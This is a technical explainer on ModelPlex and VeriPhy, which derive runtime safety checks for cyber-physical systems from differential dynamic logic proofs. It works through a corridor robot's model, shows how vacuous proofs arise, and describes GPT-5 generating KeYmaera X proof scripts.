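# Runtime safety checks derived from differential dynamic logic proofs: ModelPlex and VeriPhy

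## Why a safety proof about a model needs a check while the system runs

A cyber-physical system is a machine in which software controls physical motion, such as a ground robot, a train or an aircraft under autopilot. Engineers can prove that such a system never reaches an unsafe state, but the proof is about a model, a set of formulas describing the controller and its physical surroundings. The real machine may do something the formulas rule out. To catch such mismatches, a small program evaluates runtime safety checks, also called monitors, in every control cycle. These checks are arithmetic conditions on measured values such as distance, speed and elapsed time. While they all hold, the proved safety applies to the current run. When one fails, a simpler control action, such as a full stop, takes over.

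ModelPlex, a method from 2014, derives the conditions to check while the system runs from the model by proof, so nobody has to guess them. VeriPhy, a tool chain from 2018, puts these checks around an unverified controller and compiles the result to machine code. Both build on differential dynamic logic (dL), a logic for stating and proving claims about programs that contain differential equations.

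### A robot in a corridor

*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) uses a small robot that drives along a corridor and must not hit walls or other obstacles. It has two motors, a laser distance sensor and a top speed of 25 cm/s. In each control cycle the software reads the distance, computes a speed and sends it to the motors. A cycle takes 180 to 220 ms, mostly because the distance sensor has only a slow Python driver.

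The model has five quantities: the distance d to the obstacle, the speed v, the maximum speed V, the time t since the last control decision, and the longest time ε that may pass between two decisions. Its notation is that of hybrid programs, a small programming language that mixes discrete steps with differential equations:

```
ctrl   ≡  ( (?d ≥ εV;  v := ∗;  ?0 ≤ v ≤ V)  ∪  v := 0 );  t := 0
plant  ≡  { d′ = −v,  t′ = 1  &  t ≤ ε }
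```

The program `ctrl` describes the controller, and `plant` describes the physical part of the system. A test such as `?d ≥ εV` lets a run continue if the condition is true and discards it otherwise. A discarded run is excluded from the model's behaviors and does not represent a crash. The statement `v := ∗` gives v an arbitrary real number, and `v := 0` sets it to zero. The semicolon runs two programs in sequence, and ∪ allows a free choice between them.

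The braces hold the differential equations. The equation d′ = −v makes the distance shrink at rate v, and t′ = 1 makes t a clock, which the controller resets with `t := 0`. The condition after the & sign is the evolution domain constraint, which must hold for as long as the system follows the equations. The system may stop following them before it reaches the constraint's limit. If ε is 220 ms, the model therefore allows cycles of 180 ms and 220 ms, but not 221 ms. A star after a program, as in (ctrl; plant)∗, repeats it any number of times, including zero.

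The robot may always stop. It may drive, at any speed from 0 to V, only if it is far enough away that a full cycle at top speed would not close the distance. On the real robot, the top speed V is 250 mm/s and the cycle time ε is 220 ms. Distances are in micrometers (µm) because multiplying millimeters per second by milliseconds gives micrometers without a conversion factor. The threshold εV is then 55,000 µm, or 5.5 cm.

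`ctrl` deliberately leaves the robot's choice of speed open. The control choices that the verified model permits in each state form the control envelope, and the proof covers any controller that stays inside it. The envelope in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic (2024)* always allows full braking and allows other accelerations under conditions, so a neural network can learn to weigh braking against other goals. *CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) automatically computes the conditions of an envelope from a sketch with blanks, and looks for the most permissive ones that are still safe. *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) extends the search to two-player games.

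The corridor envelope is stricter than it needs to be. At d = 30,000 µm the model forces a stop, although a robot moving at 100 mm/s would cover only 22,000 µm before its next decision. But the simple test makes the proof easy.

### Transitions, box and diamond

The meaning of a hybrid program is a set of transitions, which are pairs of states such that the program can lead from the first to the second. A state assigns a number to every variable. For example, suppose a robot starts one cycle of `ctrl; plant` at d = 300,000 µm. It ends at 245,000 µm if the controller sets 250 mm/s and the cycle lasts 220 ms, at 282,000 µm if the controller sets 100 mm/s and the cycle lasts 180 ms, and at 300,000 µm if the controller stops it. The model allows all three transitions. The robot can cover at most 55,000 µm in one cycle, so it cannot get from 300,000 to 200,000 µm in a single cycle, but it can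 in two cycles of 200 ms each at 250 mm/s.

Two operators of dL turn transitions into claims. The box formula [α]P is true in a state if P holds after every run of the program α from there, and the diamond formula ⟨α⟩P is true if P holds after at least one run. At d = 300,000 µm the formula ⟨ctrl; plant⟩(d = 245,000) is true and ⟨ctrl; plant⟩(d = 200,000) is false. The safety claim for the robot uses the box:

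```
d ≥ 0 ∧ V ≥ 0 ∧ ε ≥ 0   →   [(ctrl; plant)∗] d ≥ 0
```

The formula means that if the robot's initial distance from the obstacle, its maximum speed and the cycle time are all non-negative, then the distance never becomes negative, however often the cycle repeats. A negative distance would mean that the robot had driven through the obstacle.

The proof needs a loop invariant, a condition that holds at the start, survives every cycle and implies safety. Here d ≥ 0 works. Suppose it holds at the start of a cycle. If the robot stops, d does not change. If it drives, the test guarantees d ≥ εV, and the robot travels at most εV because its speed is at most V and the cycle lasts at most ε, so d is still at least 0 at the end. By induction, d ≥ 0 holds for unlimited time. In practice, KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for dL, carries out and checks the proof. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical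 Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, gives its soundness-critical core as under 2,000 lines of code. Researchers have used it on ground robots, railway control and the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X.

### How the real robot leaves the model

The theorem covers only the two programs above. Platzer gives the example of renaming a verified model of a bouncing ball from `bouncing-ball.kyx` to `car.kyx` and proving it again, which does not make any car safer. A better model would help, but someone would still have to argue that it fits the car, and any further model used in that argument would need its own justification.

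For the corridor robot, the most obvious difference between model and machine is the control software. The robot does not run `ctrl` itself, and a fault in the software it does run could command 250 mm/s at d = 30,000 µm. Larger systems have the same problem. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) studies the part of Autoware, an open-source driving platform, that makes a vehicle follow a planned path. The controller's acceleration command comes from a standard feedback rule plus filtering and differences over past values, and Ishii's detailed model treats this computation as a black box. The proofs are about a more abstract model, in which acceleration and path curvature may take any values that satisfy certain constraints. They do not show that Autoware satisfies those constraints, so Ishii checks this by evaluating the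 constraints on simulator runs.

A control cycle can also take longer than the model's limit ε. The value ε = 220 ms equals the slowest cycle in the range that Bohrer and colleagues report, so it leaves no slack. If the operating system stretches one cycle to 300 ms, a robot that decides at d = 60,000 µm to drive at 250 mm/s is inside the envelope but hits the obstacle after 240 ms.

The obstacle may also move, but the equation d′ = −v is correct only if it stands still. If the obstacle approaches at 100 mm/s, the same decision at 60,000 µm leads to a collision after about 171 ms, well before the cycle ends, even though the software and clock work correctly.

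In each of these cases the theorem is still true, but it does not apply because a test or an equation in the model excludes the run. Some differences between the model and the real system are deliberate. The model lets the robot stop instantly, while the real one needs about 2.5 cm to stop from top speed, which Bohrer and colleagues account for in the sensed distance. Mitsch and Platzer (2016) defend such simplification in general in *ModelPlex*, arguing that simple models are easier to verify and fast enough for real-time decisions, and that a proof about a simple model is worth more than a failed attempt at a complicated one.

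It is impossible to prove in advance that the real system behaves like the model, because the proof would need an exact description of the real system, including its physics, and nobody has one. Mitsch and Platzer therefore check during each run whether the system fits the model. It fits if the model can also reach every state that the system reaches. A controller that drives at half the permitted speed would pass, as would one that decides more often than every ε, but one that decides less often would not.

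### Why checking the distance is not enough

The simplest check would measure d in every cycle and raise an alarm when it falls below zero, but this detects a violation too late to prevent it. Mitsch and Platzer give the example of a water tank that must not overflow, where such an alarm would sound only after the tank had overflowed. Similarly, when the robot is at d = 10,000 µm and moving at 250 mm/s, the condition d ≥ 0 still holds, but contact follows 40 ms later and the next measurement may be 220 ms away.

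Mitsch and Platzer have two objections to checking the loop invariant instead, although it is often stricter than the safety condition and, for a car that needs room to brake, would typically include the braking distance. First, the proof guarantees that a cycle is safe only if the invariant holds when the cycle begins. Once the invariant has failed, even the verified controller has no guarantee, so the system has to react earlier. Second, the invariant covers only what the model preserves, so checking it doesn't show that the real system behaves like the model. In the water tank and corridor robot examples, the invariant is the same formula as the safety condition, so checking it gives no extra warning.

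ModelPlex compares two states instead of inspecting one. One is the prior state x, with the measured values before a step, and the other is the posterior state x⁺, with the values after it. The check is whether the model has a run that leads from x to x⁺. Four single cycles of the robot, all at a commanded 250 mm/s, show the difference:

| What happens | d before (µm) | Time (ms) | d after (µm) | d ≥ 0 after? | A cycle of the model? |
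|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | 300,000 | 220 | 245,000 | yes | yes |
| Software drives when it should stop | 50,000 | 180 | 5,000 | yes | no: 50,000 < εV |
| Clock runs late | 100,000 | 300 | 25,000 | yes | no: 300 > ε |
| Obstacle approaches at 100 mm/s | 300,000 | 220 | 223,000 | yes | no: the model gives 245,000 |

The safety condition holds in every row, before and after. Only the comparison of the two states brings out the three faults.

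In dL the comparison is a diamond formula, ⟨ctrl; plant⟩(x = x⁺), which is true when at least one cycle of the model can produce the change from x to x⁺. Mitsch and Platzer therefore use both operators, the box to prove the model safe and the diamond to check whether a run fits the model. Evaluating the diamond formula while the robot drives would be impractical because it contains nondeterministic choices and a differential equation. ModelPlex uses a proof to turn it into plain arithmetic beforehand, so the robot only has to fill in the measured values.

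The check can catch the faulty command at 50,000 µm before it reaches the motors and replace it with a stop. A late clock or a moving obstacle shows up only in the next measurement. In the table this is early enough, with 223,000 µm still to go, but from 60,000 µm it would have been too late. Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that no check can guarantee safety if the real physics may stray arbitrarily far from the model, so they add a further check that looks one cycle ahead under an assumed bound on the deviation. Exact comparison also requires more accuracy than the robot's sensor provides. Its distance readings are off by up to 3 cm, or 30,000 µm, which is more than the 22,000 µm discrepancy that reveals the approaching obstacle. VeriPhy therefore uses a looser condition on the motion that keeps only what the safety proof needs.

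*Verified Models & Verified Runtime Validation*, Platzer's slides for a textbook chapter, sorts the possible checks by the part of the proved formula they test. The initial assumptions are easy to check if the quantities are measurable, and if they fail, the machine does not start. Each control decision gets a check that can overrule it. The physics can only be observed and compared with the model, and a mismatch triggers the best available fallback. A check of the safety condition itself comes too late to prevent a violation. No check helps if the proved condition was the wrong one. For example, d ≥ 0 does not cover a person who walks into the side of the robot.

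### Simplex, ModelPlex and VeriPhy

The idea of guarding complicated software with something simple is older than ModelPlex. Its standard form is computer scientist Lui Sha's Simplex architecture, in which a complex controller runs while it is safe and a simple, verified one takes over otherwise. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with two sorting programs, a slow one with a correctness proof and a fast one without. The fast program runs first, under a timer, and may rearrange the list but not change its items. A quick test then checks whether the output is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list, so the combined system is always correct and usually fast.

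It is often impossible to tell whether a control command is correct. Sha argues that it is enough to tell whether the resulting state still lies within the stability margin. The Boeing 777 uses a similar principle. Its sophisticated main controller should keep the aircraft within the region that a second controller, based on the 747's older control laws, can handle.

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2014) extended this to models with differential equations, and the conference talk that year was subtitled "Simplex for Hybrid System Models". Its checks run between the controller and the motors, as the Simplex switch does. Unlike Simplex, according to Platzer, ModelPlex derives its checks from the verified model together with a proof of their correctness, and the checks cover the physics as well as the control decisions. The 2014 version produced large conditions with redundant parts, which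 unverified external tools had to simplify. The 2016 article moved the whole derivation into KeYmaera X.

ModelPlex ends with formulas over the real numbers, and no processor computes with real numbers exactly. VeriPhy covers the remaining distance to an executable program. From the model to the machine code the steps are:

1. Write the model as a hybrid program and prove it safe in KeYmaera X, with a loop invariant.
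2. Derive the checks on control decisions and on the physics, combine them with the untrusted controller and a proved fallback into one program, the sandbox, and prove the sandbox safe.
3. Replace the real numbers by intervals of 32-bit integers, and treat a check that comes out neither clearly true nor clearly false as failed. Isabelle/HOL, a general-purpose theorem prover, holds the proof that this is sound.
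4. Implement the sandbox in CakeML, a programming language whose compiler has a correctness proof in the prover HOL4, and compile it for ARM or x64 processors.

Bohrer and colleagues combine the proofs of these steps into one theorem about the machine code. For the robot, the theorem means that d ≥ 0 holds in the real world as long as the sensors and motors work as specified, the sandbox reports no physical behavior that violates the model, and the sandbox does not run out of memory.

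## Preparing a model and proof from which checks can be derived

Bohrer and colleagues built VeriPhy for models of the form (ctrl; plant)∗, with a bound ε on the time between decisions. In the corridor robot's model, the clock t and the constraint `t ≤ ε` enforce this bound. Without the constraint, the robot could keep moving for any length of time after a decision, and the only safe command would be to stop.

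ModelPlex alone is more flexible. Mitsch and Platzer also apply it to models without a loop, but they guarantee automatic derivation only for models of the shape above with no further loops inside `ctrl` or `plant`.

The other input is a safety proof that uses a loop invariant. Users write the proof as a script in Bellerophon, the proof language of KeYmaera X, and VeriPhy begins by checking this script. VeriPhy needs the steps of the proof as well as its result, because it later turns one of the proof's formulas into a runtime check.

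### The three conditions on the loop invariant

A formula J proves a safety claim as a loop invariant if three formulas hold in every state:

```
start:   assumptions  →  J
step:    J  →  [ctrl; plant] J
goal:    J  →  safety condition
```

For the robot, J is d ≥ 0. This is both one of the assumptions and the safety condition, so the start and goal conditions hold immediately.

The step condition holds because the robot cannot cover more than the tested distance in one cycle. More precisely, d ≥ v(ε − t) holds throughout the cycle. Right after a decision, t is 0, so the formula becomes d ≥ vε, which follows from J if the robot stops and from the test if it drives. During the motion, d and v(ε − t) both have derivative −v, so the formula stays true until the cycle ends. At that point t is at most ε and v is not negative, so v(ε − t) is at least 0, and therefore d is too.

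One could also solve the differential equation, which gives a distance of d − vt after time t. Using d ≥ v(ε − t) instead is useful later, because VeriPhy checks the robot's measured motion against this looser condition.

Bohrer and colleagues report that KeYmaera X usually proves models like theirs automatically once someone supplies the invariants. Larger models take more work. Mitsch and Platzer list 38 proof steps for a water tank, 969 for a cruise control system and 3,350 for a ground robot that avoids obstacles. A model with more control branches does not always need a longer proof. Their model of the European train control system has eight branches, more than any of the others, but its proof took 193 steps.

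### Which control choices to permit

The runtime check can only accept commands that the model permits, so an overly restrictive model causes unnecessary overrides. Mitsch and Platzer's water tank controller may choose any inflow up to (m − x)/ε, where x is the water level, m the maximum level, and ε the length of a full control cycle. The largest permitted inflow would fill the tank exactly to the top in one full cycle. A model that permitted only half as much would be just as safe, but its check would reject many harmless commands.

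The robot's envelope can be widened with little change to the proof, because the step condition requires only d ≥ εv. The controller can pick v first and then test d ≥ εv, instead of testing d ≥ εV before it picks a speed. At d = 30,000 µm, where the original model forces a stop, the robot may then drive at up to 136 mm/s.

With acceleration the arithmetic gets harder. Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues (2022), in *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic*, verify a safety controller for a car that must stop for stationary obstacles. It lets a requested acceleration pass if the distance to the obstacle is at least

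```
vT + A·T²/2 + (v + A·T)²/(2B)
```

Here v is the current speed, T the longest cycle, A the maximum acceleration and B the assumed braking rate. The formula covers the distance the car travels in one cycle at full acceleration and the distance it then needs to brake. It uses A even if the driving software requests gentle acceleration. A condition on the requested value would be less restrictive, but the proof would then need a separate case for cars that stop before the cycle ends. Kabra and colleagues show that a most permissive winning policy always exists for hybrid games, so the modeler has to decide how much of it is worth proving.

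The envelope must contain an action that is available in every state where the invariant holds. For the robot this is `v := 0`, which has no test in front of it. If an engineer put the test `?d ≥ 10,000` there, thinking that the robot should already have stopped by that point, the safety proof would still succeed, because a box formula covers only runs that pass their tests. But at 9,000 µm the model would permit no command, so the sandbox would have no fallback action.

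An action can also pass its test and still be useless. In the water tank model, draining at full rate always passes, but when the tank is empty, the evolution domain constraint x ≥ 0 prevents the differential equation with a negative flow from running for any positive time. A flow of zero is available at every level.

How much of the derivation is automatic depends on the choice of differential equations. Equations whose solutions are polynomials in time, such as d − vt, help because comparing two measured states exactly then takes only ordinary arithmetic. For their ground robot model, whose equations have no such solutions, Mitsch and Platzer derived a check on control decisions, which does not need them, but list no check on motion. More realistic equations that include sensor error or disturbance can also make the derivation harder, but the resulting checks raise fewer false alarms.

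### When the proof succeeds for the wrong reason

A box formula is true if no run of the model violates its postcondition, so it is also true if the model has no runs. A proof that holds for this reason is called vacuous, and KeYmaera X correctly accepts it. A modeling mistake can remove every run, or only the dangerous ones. The table shows six changes to the robot model, each of which leaves the safety claim provable.

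| Change to the robot model | Why the proof still succeeds | What the derived checks do |
|---|---|---|
| `t ≥ ε` instead of `t ≤ ε`, with ε > 0 | The plant cannot start at t = 0, so no cycle has a run | Reject every command, even a stop |
| `?0 ≤ v ≤ −V` instead of `?0 ≤ v ≤ V` | No driving speed passes the test if V > 0 | Accept only a stop, so the robot never moves |
| `t := 0` missing, with t ≥ 0 at the start | All cycles together last at most ε | Fail by the end of the second cycle |
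| `d ≥ 0` added to the domain constraint, distance test removed | The plant excludes every collision | Accept 250 mm/s right in front of a wall and fail only after contact |
| `d := ∗; ?d ≥ εV` at the start of each cycle, distance test removed | The obstacle always moves far enough away | Reject every command, even a stop, when a real wall is closer than 5.5 cm |
| ε set to 100 ms | The proof holds for every ε ≥ 0 | Fail in every cycle, because real cycles take longer |

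The change to the domain constraint is the most dangerous of the six. The other mistakes show up as a robot that does not move or as constant alarms, usually on the first test drive. Adding `d ≥ 0` to the constraint causes no visible problem until the robot hits something. A domain constraint should therefore state only what physics or the timer enforces. For the water tank, x ≥ 0 is legitimate because the amount of water cannot be negative, but x ≤ m would assume that the tank never overflows.

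Because the proof treats ε as a symbol, engineers can correct a wrong value without redoing the proof. A larger value than necessary reduces performance. For example, at ε = 1 s the robot would have to stop 25 cm from the wall instead of 5.5 cm. Too small a value makes the robot unusable, because VeriPhy's program leaves its control loop the first time the robot's motion violates the model, and a cycle longer than ε counts as a violation. Mitsch and Platzer treat frequent violations as a sign that the model is inadequate and needs revision. Therefore, ε must be at least as long as the longest cycle that engineers measure on the real machine.

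### Finding such faults before deployment

A vacuous proof is easy to detect with a diamond formula. Selvaraj and colleagues suggest proving that at least one run of a cycle reaches a safe state. In the robot model with `t ≥ ε`, no run exists, so this proof fails. The test misses the other faults in the table because a model needs only one harmless run to pass. Even a plant with no time left passes, because a differential equation may run for zero seconds.

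A stronger test removes the controller from the model and checks whether a cycle still preserves the invariant. If it does, the proof has shown nothing about the controller. Selvaraj and colleagues demonstrate this on a version of their car model that assumes too much. It assumes that the ordinary driving software never requests an acceleration that would carry the car farther in one cycle than its braking distance, and that obstacles only appear where the car can still brake for them. Together these assumptions keep the car safe without any safety controller, so KeYmaera X proves the model safe even with a faulty one. In the robot model, the controller can be removed by letting the speed be anything from 0 to V. The proof then fails for the correct model, as it should, but still succeeds for the one with `d ≥ 0` in its domain constraint.

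The fault in the fifth row of the table, where the obstacle always leaves the car room to stop, is harder to spot because the assumption behind it looks reasonable. The car model assumes that the car can still stop before the obstacle at the start of each cycle, since no controller can avoid an obstacle that appears right in front of the bumper. The faulty controller checks only that the car would not reach the obstacle during one cycle at full acceleration, and does not account for the braking distance after that.

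Selvaraj and colleagues give an example, stated here in meters and seconds. A car stands 1 m from an obstacle. Its maximum acceleration is 2 m/s², its braking rate is 3 m/s², and each cycle lasts 1 s. The controller lets the car accelerate at 1.8 m/s². One second later the car is 0.1 m from the obstacle and moving at 1.8 m/s, so it would need 0.54 m to stop. But the model requires every cycle to begin with an obstacle the car can brake for, so the obstacle jumps at least 0.44 m forward at the start of the next cycle. The invariant "the car has not passed the obstacle" holds through every cycle, and KeYmaera X proves the controller safe.

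To fix this, they require that wherever the loop invariant holds, the model allows the obstacle to stay where it is or move farther away. The invariant above fails this condition. The stronger invariant "the car can still brake in time" satisfies it, but the faulty controller does not preserve that invariant, so the safety proof fails. After Selvaraj and colleagues added the missing braking distance to the controller's test, they proved safety along with both extra conditions, the one on the obstacle and the one that rules out a superfluous controller.

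These conditions only compare parts of the model with each other, so they cannot show that the braking rate is right or that obstacles on a real road stand still.

### Letting a language model write the proof

Finding invariants and proof steps has usually required an expert. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2026) tests whether OpenAI's language model GPT-5 can do this work. GPT-5 receives a formula and a guide to Bellerophon and proposes a proof script, which KeYmaera X runs. If the script fails, GPT-5 summarizes what went wrong and tries again. Its mistakes waste time and money but do not produce false theorems, because KeYmaera X checks the proof.

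The system works backward through the program. It computes the easy conditions directly and has GPT-5 guess the hard ones, such as loop invariants. A solver or KeYmaera X then checks the guesses. The five test problems were predator and prey populations, a train with air brakes, a chemical reaction, a coolant system for a nuclear plant and an oscillator. In a second experiment, GPT-5 also had to find the control envelope and some of the initial assumptions, guided by an informal description of the desired strategy.

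| Task | Earlier automatic tools | GPT-5 with parts of the system removed | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove a given model safe | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5, without summaries | 5 of 5 |
| Find a verified control envelope | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5, without GPT-5's help in proofs and backtracking | 4 of 5 |

A proof counted as found if one of eight attempts succeeded within a total budget of $24, and an envelope counted as found if one of four attempts succeeded within $10. The coolant proof had taken a human expert three days, while two batches of four parallel attempts took 47 and 40 minutes and cost $12.70 together. Luck plays a part. On the population problem, the first batch used up its $12 without finding a proof, while the second found a 49-line script for $3.60. The sample is also small, with only five problems, which the researchers chose themselves.

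This automates the search for the loop invariant, the proof steps and the envelope conditions needed to prepare a model for ModelPlex. Kabra and colleagues also verify that a synthesized policy never gets stuck, which rules out a missing fallback. When they removed the initial planning step, GPT-5 found a verified policy for only three problems, and one of those policies did not follow the strategy the user had asked for.

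Engineers still have to write the differential equations, the safety condition and the assumptions about the surroundings. Nothing in the procedure compares these with the real machine, so a domain constraint that excludes every collision would only make GPT-5's task easier. Some of the five models would also need changes before VeriPhy or the automatic derivation could use them. The population model has no bound ε on the time between decisions, the train model has a nested loop, and the solution for the chemical reaction is not a polynomial.

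## Deriving the check on the controller's decisions

After the model is proved safe, the next step is to derive the controller monitor, which decides whether a proposed command may reach the motors. The monitor compares the prior state, when the control software starts to compute, with the posterior state, after the software has chosen a speed and reset the clock. The robot has not moved between the two. The monitor must accept the command only if the program `ctrl` could have turned the prior state into the posterior state.

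Mitsch and Platzer start from the whole model, because that is what the safety proof covers, and then narrow it to the controller.

### From two states to a formula

A formula can mention variables but not states, so the posterior values need names of their own. For every variable x that the program can change, Mitsch and Platzer add a new variable x⁺ that occurs nowhere in the program. The robot's model changes d, v and t, which gives the formula

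```
Υ⁺  ≡  d = d⁺ ∧ v = v⁺ ∧ t = t⁺
```

This is called state recall. The program never writes to d⁺, v⁺ and t⁺, so they keep the recorded values during a run. The formula ⟨(ctrl; plant)∗⟩Υ⁺ is therefore true if some run of the model ends with exactly the recorded distance, speed and clock time.

Lemma 4 makes this precise for any hybrid program α and any two states that agree on every variable α does not change. The program has a run from the first state to the second if and only if ⟨α⟩Υ⁺ is true when the plain variables take their values from the first state and the marked ones from the second. The proof uses the facts that a program changes only the variables it writes to and that its runs depend only on the variables it reads.

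The two states have to agree on all other variables because Υ⁺ does not mention them. If faulty software changed the maximum speed V from 250 to 400 mm/s, no run of the model could produce this change, but the formula might still be true. An engineer can catch this by adding V = V⁺ to Υ⁺, and Mitsch and Platzer prove that such additions are always allowed. They also show that variables irrelevant to the model, such as the water temperature in the tank example, may change freely if Υ⁺ covers every variable that matters to the model, the safety condition and the check.

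### Removing the loop and the motion

The formula ⟨(ctrl; plant)∗⟩Υ⁺ is exact but impractical to evaluate on the robot. Any simpler formula that implies it can replace it, because the model connects the two states whenever the simpler formula is true. If the simpler formula is false although the exact one is true, the robot stops unnecessarily, but this is not dangerous. A weaker formula would be dangerous, because it could be true for a command that the model forbids. Each step of the derivation must therefore produce a formula that is equivalent to the previous one or stronger.

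The derivation first removes the loop. Lemma 5 states that ⟨α⟩P → ⟨α∗⟩P is valid, meaning true in all states. If one cycle can end in P, then so can the loop, because it can run just once. The converse is false, and the formula without the loop rejects changes that need two cycles, such as the robot's move from 300,000 to 200,000 µm. This is not a problem if the program runs the check in every cycle, and cycles that each fit the model together form a run of the whole loop.

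Lemma 6 then removes the motion. It states that H ∧ P → ⟨x′ = θ & H⟩P is valid, where x′ = θ is a differential equation and H is its evolution domain constraint. This holds because a differential equation may run for zero seconds, which changes nothing but requires H to be true. For the robot, H is t ≤ ε, so ⟨ctrl⟩⟨plant⟩Υ⁺ becomes ⟨ctrl⟩(Υ⁺ ∧ t ≤ ε). The new formula is stronger because it is true only if the distance has not changed yet, but this is the case right after a decision.

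This replacement takes place inside the diamond of `ctrl`. It is sound there because a condition that is harder to meet after a program cannot make the diamond formula easier to satisfy. Under a negation the effect would reverse. Platzer points out that the number of negations around a formula determines which direction of an implication a proof may use. The whole chain, with an arrow pointing from each stronger statement to the one it implies, is:

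```
the model can lead from the prior to the posterior state
   ⇔   ⟨(ctrl; plant)∗⟩ Υ⁺          Lemma 4
   ⇐   ⟨ctrl; plant⟩ Υ⁺             Lemma 5
   ⇐   ⟨ctrl⟩ (Υ⁺ ∧ t ≤ ε)          Lemma 6
   ⇐   arithmetic                   dL proof
```

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines the controller monitor by the same one-way relation. The monitor is a function that takes a state and an action and returns true or false. If it returns true, `ctrl` must be able to produce that action in that state. The monitor may still return false for some actions that `ctrl` can produce.

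### Proving what can be proved beforehand

The last line of the chain is the job of Algorithm 1 in Mitsch and Platzer's article. It tries to prove the diamond formula and keeps whatever it cannot prove:

```
goals := { ⟨(ctrl; plant)∗⟩ Υ⁺ };  checks := { }
while goals is not empty:
    take a formula g out of goals
    if g contains no programs:
        if g is not valid, add g to checks
    else:
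        apply a dL proof rule to g and put the result into goals
return the conjunction of all formulas in checks
```

A further input selects the kind of check and thereby the proof rules. For a controller monitor, these include Lemma 6.

The proof attempt is bound to fail, because the model cannot lead from every state to every other state, but it reduces the program to arithmetic formulas. The algorithm drops the formulas that are true for all numbers. The remaining ones would complete the proof if they were true, which depends on the measured values. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a verification study of safety rules for self-driving cars, describes checking them as finishing the proof at runtime for two concrete states.

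This division of labor also keeps the work in each control cycle small. Deciding whether an arithmetic formula holds for all real numbers can take time doubly exponential in the formula's length. Evaluating it for given numbers takes a number of operations proportional to that length, although the check must also account for rounding on a real processor.

Algorithm 1 takes only the program as input, not the safety proof. If the modeler had written the test `?d ≥ 0` instead of `?d ≥ εV`, the algorithm would still derive a check from this unsafe model, and the check would accept 250 mm/s at 10,000 µm. Passing the check shows that a command agrees with the model, but the safety proof is needed to show that such commands are safe. Mitsch and Platzer note that this proof could also come from a different verification method, while deriving the check requires a logic with both box and diamond modalities.

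### The robot's check, axiom by axiom

The derivation for the robot needs one axiom for each kind of statement in `ctrl`:

| Statement | Axiom |
|---|---|
| Sequence | ⟨α; β⟩P ↔ ⟨α⟩⟨β⟩P |
| Choice | ⟨α ∪ β⟩P ↔ ⟨α⟩P ∨ ⟨β⟩P |
| Test | ⟨?Q⟩P ↔ Q ∧ P |
| Assignment | ⟨x := e⟩P(x) ↔ P(e) |
| Arbitrary value | ⟨x := ∗⟩P ↔ ∃x P |

All five are equivalences, so they neither strengthen nor weaken the formula. A choice turns into an "or" because a diamond formula is true if at least one branch succeeds. In their 2014 talk, Mitsch and Platzer illustrated this with a model that may climb or descend. The resulting check is true if the observed step fits either maneuver.

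After Lemmas 5 and 6 the formula for the robot is ⟨ctrl⟩(Υ⁺ ∧ t ≤ ε). The program `ctrl` consists of the speed decision, shortened here to `decide`, and the clock reset:

```
⟨decide; t := 0⟩ (Υ⁺ ∧ t ≤ ε)
```

The sequence axiom separates the clock reset from the rest, and the assignment axiom replaces t by 0. Let R stand for what now has to hold after the speed decision:

```
R  ≡  d = d⁺ ∧ v = v⁺ ∧ 0 = t⁺ ∧ 0 ≤ ε
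```

The choice axiom splits the decision into driving and stopping:

```
⟨?d ≥ εV; v := ∗; ?0 ≤ v ≤ V⟩ R   ∨   ⟨v := 0⟩ R
```

In the stopping part, the assignment axiom puts 0 in place of v:

```
d = d⁺ ∧ 0 = v⁺ ∧ 0 = t⁺ ∧ 0 ≤ ε
```

In the driving part, the two tests become conditions and the arbitrary speed becomes an existential quantifier:

```
d ≥ εV  ∧  ∃v (0 ≤ v ≤ V ∧ d = d⁺ ∧ v = v⁺ ∧ 0 = t⁺ ∧ 0 ≤ ε)
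```

This says that some speed v meets all the conditions in the brackets. One of them is v = v⁺, so v⁺ is the only candidate. Putting v⁺ in place of v removes the quantifier:

```
d ≥ εV ∧ 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V ∧ d = d⁺ ∧ 0 = t⁺ ∧ 0 ≤ ε
```

The driving and stopping parts share three conditions. Collecting them gives the controller monitor:

```
((d ≥ εV ∧ 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V) ∨ v⁺ = 0)  ∧  t⁺ = 0  ∧  d⁺ = d  ∧  ε ≥ 0
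```

The first bracket is the control envelope. The condition t⁺ = 0 requires a clock reset, because otherwise the limit ε on the next cycle would be measured from the wrong moment. The condition d⁺ = d forbids the control software from overwriting the stored distance. Otherwise, a faulty program could set it to 300,000, and later comparisons would use a false value. The old speed v does not appear because `ctrl` never reads it.

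The condition ε ≥ 0 involves only a constant, so the robot can check it once at the start. The safety claim also assumes V ≥ 0. The derivation does not produce this as a separate condition, because 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V already implies it and stopping does not require it. The robot should therefore check V ≥ 0 at the start, along with the other initial assumptions.

On the real robot the threshold εV is 55,000 µm. If the software resets the clock and leaves the distance alone, the result depends on the envelope:

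| d (µm) | Proposed v⁺ (mm/s) | d ≥ 55,000? | 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ 250? | v⁺ = 0? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54,000 | 240 | no | yes | no | reject |
| 56,000 | 240 | yes | yes | no | accept |
| 54,000 | 0 | no | yes | yes | accept |
| 56,000 | 260 | yes | no | no | reject |

The rejection in the first row is unnecessary, since the robot would cover at most 240 · 220 = 52,800 µm before its next decision. The check rejects the command because the model does not allow it. The derivation added no restriction after the two lemmas, since every later step was an equivalence. In the wider envelope, the controller picks a speed first and then tests d ≥ εv, so the test falls inside the quantifier. The same steps then turn it into d ≥ εv⁺, which accepts 240 mm/s at 54,000 µm.

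*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) gives a check of this second kind for a car whose controller sets the velocity. The check is p⁺ = p ∧ p + Tv⁺ > 0 ∧ t⁺ = 0, where p is the position and T is the cycle time. It requires the chosen velocity v⁺ to keep the position positive for a full cycle.

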